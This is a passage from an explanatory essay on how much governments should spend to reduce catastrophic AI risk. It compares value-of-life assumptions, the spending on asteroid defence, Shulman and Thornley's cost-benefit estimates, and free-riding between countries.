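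In the last row, an analyst uses the US value everywhere and poor people pay for their own protection. They would give up more than a third of their income, over twice the American share, for protection they value at less than that. If rich countries paid instead, valuing every life at $10 million would be much easier to defend.

The opposite mistake is to use a global value of life with a US income. The global value of $2.7 million is for people with the world's average income, so consumption has to be scaled down to match. With that change, the share of GDP to spend is still 15.8% at ε = 1. An analyst who left consumption at $56,000 would conclude that Americans should spend 1.5%, or nothing if the value of life were below about $2.4 million.

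Equity weights don't change the share of income worth spending if everyone pays in proportion to income and ε is 1. In the two-region example, with incomes of $60,000 and $10,000, a fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $15.6 trillion unweighted, or 12% of the world's yearly income of $130 trillion. Weighted with the richer region's income as the reference, it is worth $57.6 trillion. But a dollar from the poorer region then counts as six, so the world's weighted income is $480 trillion and the share is still 12%. If the richer region pays the whole bill, the weights raise the value of the lives saved without raising the cost. This would justify spending up to 3.7 times as much, at least until the bill became large enough to make the richer region poor.

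### What asteroid defence implies

Governments may not value lives in a catastrophe at anything close to the official rate. Chevalier tests this with asteroids. Like AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and one country's defence against either also protects the others. Congress told NASA in 2005 to track large objects near Earth, but serious work on deflecting them began only in 2015. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing into it.

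She works out the value of a life that would justify the money spent:

- An asteroid that could end civilization strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together the yearly risk to the United States is 2.4 in a million.
- She guesses that the programme has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million Americans.
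- The cost, on a generous estimate, is $3 billion.

Dividing the cost by the deaths averted gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

Chevalier calls this a back-of-the-envelope guess and lists reasons why the figure could be higher. Early spending may have bought more safety per dollar than later spending would, DART may have gone better than expected when NASA funded it, and the monitoring has to continue. Her calculation also treats a strike on one American city as if it killed every American. If only civilization-ending asteroids count, the programme averts about 2,400 American deaths and the implied value rises to $1.2 million, still less than a sixth of the benchmark.

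The gap is far wider when deaths outside the United States are counted. An asteroid that killed all Americans would presumably kill the other 7.7 billion people too, so halving that risk for ten years averts about 57,000 deaths worldwide. At a cost of $3 billion, this implies a value of about $50,000 per life, or 2% of the OECD's global average.

Europe provides a rough check on how spending changes with income. It covers about the same share of the Earth's surface as the United States, so a city-destroying asteroid is about as likely to hit it. Output per person and estimates of the VSL are both about half the US level. Chevalier puts European spending, again generously, at $193 million a year, compared with roughly $300 million in the United States. Per person, that is also about half the US level, which is consistent with ε = 1, whereas ε = 1.5 would imply about 35%. But one pair of regions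 is weak evidence, and no plausible elasticity explains why other countries spend almost nothing.

The low spending doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. She suggests that spending may be low because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they can't judge whether a budget is adequate for such a small risk. Judging the budget should be even harder for AI, because even experts disagree about the probability. She also notes that Congress and the president kept up asteroid spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

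Asteroid spending is therefore a poor guide to how much a government should spend on AI safety, but it is a reasonable warning that actual spending may be too low. Asteroid deflection is also much better understood than any method of making AI safe, so voters have even less assurance that money for AI safety would achieve anything.

### Whose lives count, and at what value

US spending on reducing catastrophic risk can pass a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to anyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

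Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The package therefore saves at least 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, which the paper calls more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

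Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. They assume that a $400 billion package, about 1.3% of one year's US output, would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. That is more than 20 times the effect in Jones's baseline, where the same money would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. They support their figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them, rather than by deriving it from evidence on each measure in the package.

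In the cautious case, counting lives saved worldwide changes the benefit far more than lowering the value of each life. The package breaks even at a VSL of $4.3 million. An analyst who replaced the US value with the global $2.7 million but still counted only Americans would value the benefit at about $250 billion and reject the package. If she counted everyone, the package would save 5 million lives, and the benefit at the same VSL would be $6.9 trillion.

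A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies the same method to different risk estimates, taken from a 2022 tournament in which more than 200 forecasters spent four months predicting the chance of various disasters. The superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated a 3.85% chance of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050. The post converts this into 37.4 million expected deaths worldwide, including 1.4 million American deaths.

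It then values a 1% relative cut in that 3.85% risk. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the cut is worth $44 billion if only Americans count and $1,144 billion if everyone does. The post notes that the VSL is lower in many countries, but uses $7 million for all of them to represent a hypothetical actor who would pay the US rate for anyone. Applying the OECD's global average to the same deaths would give about $440 billion, less than half the global figure at the US rate but still ten times the figure for Americans alone.

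The post warns that its author hadn't checked the workings, and its figures for AI depend on which forecast is used. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, and experts in the field at 5%. This sevenfold difference changes the figures more than scaling the value of a life to income does, but much less than leaving out foreigners does.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, presented Jones's results to an audience outside the United States in a May 2026 lecture, available from the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He explained the VSL and spoke of combining it with the current global population, but didn't give an Australian value of a life. He reported that spending 1% of GDP a year could be justified without counting future generations, and that the average across Jones's simulations was more than 8%.

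Using Australia's value of a statistical life (VSL) might justify much less spending. The official figure, $2.7 million, is about a quarter of the US value scaled for income. Putting that lower ratio of VSL to income into Jones's model cuts the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk from 15.8% to about 1.2%. Australia is a rich country, so the difference comes from how its government values lives rather than from lower incomes.

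| Source | Whose lives count | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | A typical American's own life | $10 million, tested from $5 million to $15 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | Americans | $7 million to $11.8 million |
| *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* | Americans, then everyone | $7 million for both |
| Chevalier | Americans | $0.75 million, implied by spending |
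| Australian Treasury | The global population, in words | Jones's US-based results |

Americans are about 4% of the people at risk, so a US-only count leaves out about 96% of the lives that safer AI would save. If every life has the same value, the full benefit is about 24 times the American part. If values scale with income, a US-only count leaves out less of the benefit, because American lives are assigned a higher value. The OECD's figures are $8.5 million for an American and $2.7 million for the average person. With these figures, Americans account for 13% of the total value, so a US-only count leaves out 87% of the benefit, and the full benefit is about seven and a half times the American part.

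Shulman and Thornley leave foreigners out mainly to show that the case for spending doesn't depend on counting them. They say in a footnote that there is a case for including them, since saving foreign lives is morally important and the Biden administration already counted climate damage abroad. They also want cost-benefit analysis to include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as concern for people in other countries. That would give foreign lives some value in a US budget, though probably much less than American lives.

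### Who would pay

If safety research works, it protects people in every country, whether or not their government paid for it. Chevalier contrasts this with Covid vaccines, which a government could give to its own citizens first. She expects some countries to leave the cost of AI safety to others, as most already do with protection against asteroids. The incentive to do this is stronger for AI because developing it is profitable.

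Suppose two economies in Jones's model are each as large as the US economy, have a V/c of 180, and face the same 10% risk. If each government counts only its own people and takes the other's spending as given, each spends 9% of GDP and the risk falls to 6.4%. If they agree on a joint budget that counts both populations, each spends 13.3% and the risk falls to 5.8%. Both are better off with the agreement, but each would do better still by breaking it while the other kept to it.

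Small countries have even less reason to act alone. In this example, a country with less than about 24% of US output would spend nothing on its own, even if its people valued their lives as Americans do relative to income. Its budget is too small to change the risk much, and most of the benefit goes to foreigners. At ε = 1.5, a country with one-sixth of US income per person would spend nothing unless its economy were more than half the size of the US economy.

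A low contribution from a country, whether poor or rich, is therefore weak evidence that its people place a low value on their lives. The Australian Treasury's lecture calls the survival of the species a global public good and concludes that a country of Australia's size will have more influence by excelling in a narrow field, such as testing AI systems or biosecurity, than by attempting everything.

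Sharing costs also makes larger projects worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone. A group of countries could split the cost so that each gains more than it pays. With every life valued at the global average, the same measure is worth almost seven times its cost.

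Companies within a country also have an incentive to leave safety to others. Gilson quotes Jones describing the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little and that it may be safer than its rivals. Jones suggests, among other things, taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. This would raise money from the activity that creates the risk, but the right size of the tax would still depend on whether the government counted only the 340 million lives in the US or all 8 billion worldwide.
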